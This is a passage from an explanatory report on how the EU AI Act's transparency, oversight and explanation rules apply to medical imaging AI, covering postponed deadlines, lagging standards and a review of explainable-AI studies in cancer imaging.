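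The main provision is Article 13 of the Act, in the European Commission's current edition. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks. They need to cover its ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable".

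A radiologist can interpret an output without knowing how the network computed it. The chest X-ray product tested in Munich, for example, missed almost half of consolidations at the vendor's threshold. A radiologist who knows this miss rate, which a heatmap wouldn't show, will understand that a negative result is weak evidence of a healthy lung.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, covers human oversight. The people in charge of a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what they should take into account, so it doesn't oblige the provider to build a particular tool. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to over-rely on a system's output. A persuasive explanation could reduce that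 awareness, as the boxes in the Johns Hopkins experiment may have done.

*Article 86* of the Act, also in the European Commission's edition, gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of the part an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only to certain decisions that have serious effects and rely on systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, so some hospital software could be covered. The right does not cover a diagnostic device that counts as high-risk only because of the product-safety rules in Annex I. Even where the right applies, a hospital could explain how staff used a score without explaining how the network produced it.

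The best support for the stronger reading is *Recital 72*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, which says that high-risk systems should be designed to let deployers "understand how the AI system works". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Knowing how a system works in general is also different from having the reasons for each prediction.

None of the high-risk requirements in Articles 13 and 14 applied to medical devices as of December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them:

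| Systems | Date the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Covered by product-safety law in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group. Products already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A heatmap product sold to a private clinic in 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 13.

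The technical standards that would turn these broad phrases into tests are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Medical devices may also leave this part of the Act before the rules take effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical device rules and change the list in Annex I. The TÜV association, which represents German inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s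 public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

The July amendment made such a move for machinery, shifting it to another section of Annex I. According to the law firm Steptoe, only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to machinery directly. The Commission has to write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules instead. If medical devices were moved in the same way, hospitals could gain or lose transparency, depending on what the device rules then required.

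### What developers provide

Fotopoulos reviewed 371 studies of explainable AI in cancer imaging, published from 2017 to 2024. The review covers radiology but not pathology. The explanations were purely post hoc in 305 studies (82.2%), and only 21 (5.7%) used intrinsically interpretable models. Few developers had therefore followed Rudin's advice.

Just over half of the studies, 193, reported validating their explanations. Most often, researchers asked experts or users whether the explanations seemed right (104 studies). Only 10 studies relied on quantitative measures alone, and another 74 combined approaches. The paper's category counts add up to 196, so it may count a few studies twice, but the difference is too small to change the overall pattern.

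Only 65 studies (17.5%) shared their code. Without the code and the trained model, outsiders can't repeat a deletion test or randomise the weights, so they have to take the published heatmaps on trust. Only 45 (12.1%) reported integrating the model into a decision-support system, and few reached clinical use. Most of this research is therefore far from the point where a regulator would have to decide whether its explanations are good enough.

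The figures on prospective testing and human users for products already on the market cover the device as a whole, not its explanations. There is no agreed standard for explanation features, so a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer which method produced a product's heatmap, or whether anyone has tested the heatmap's fidelity.
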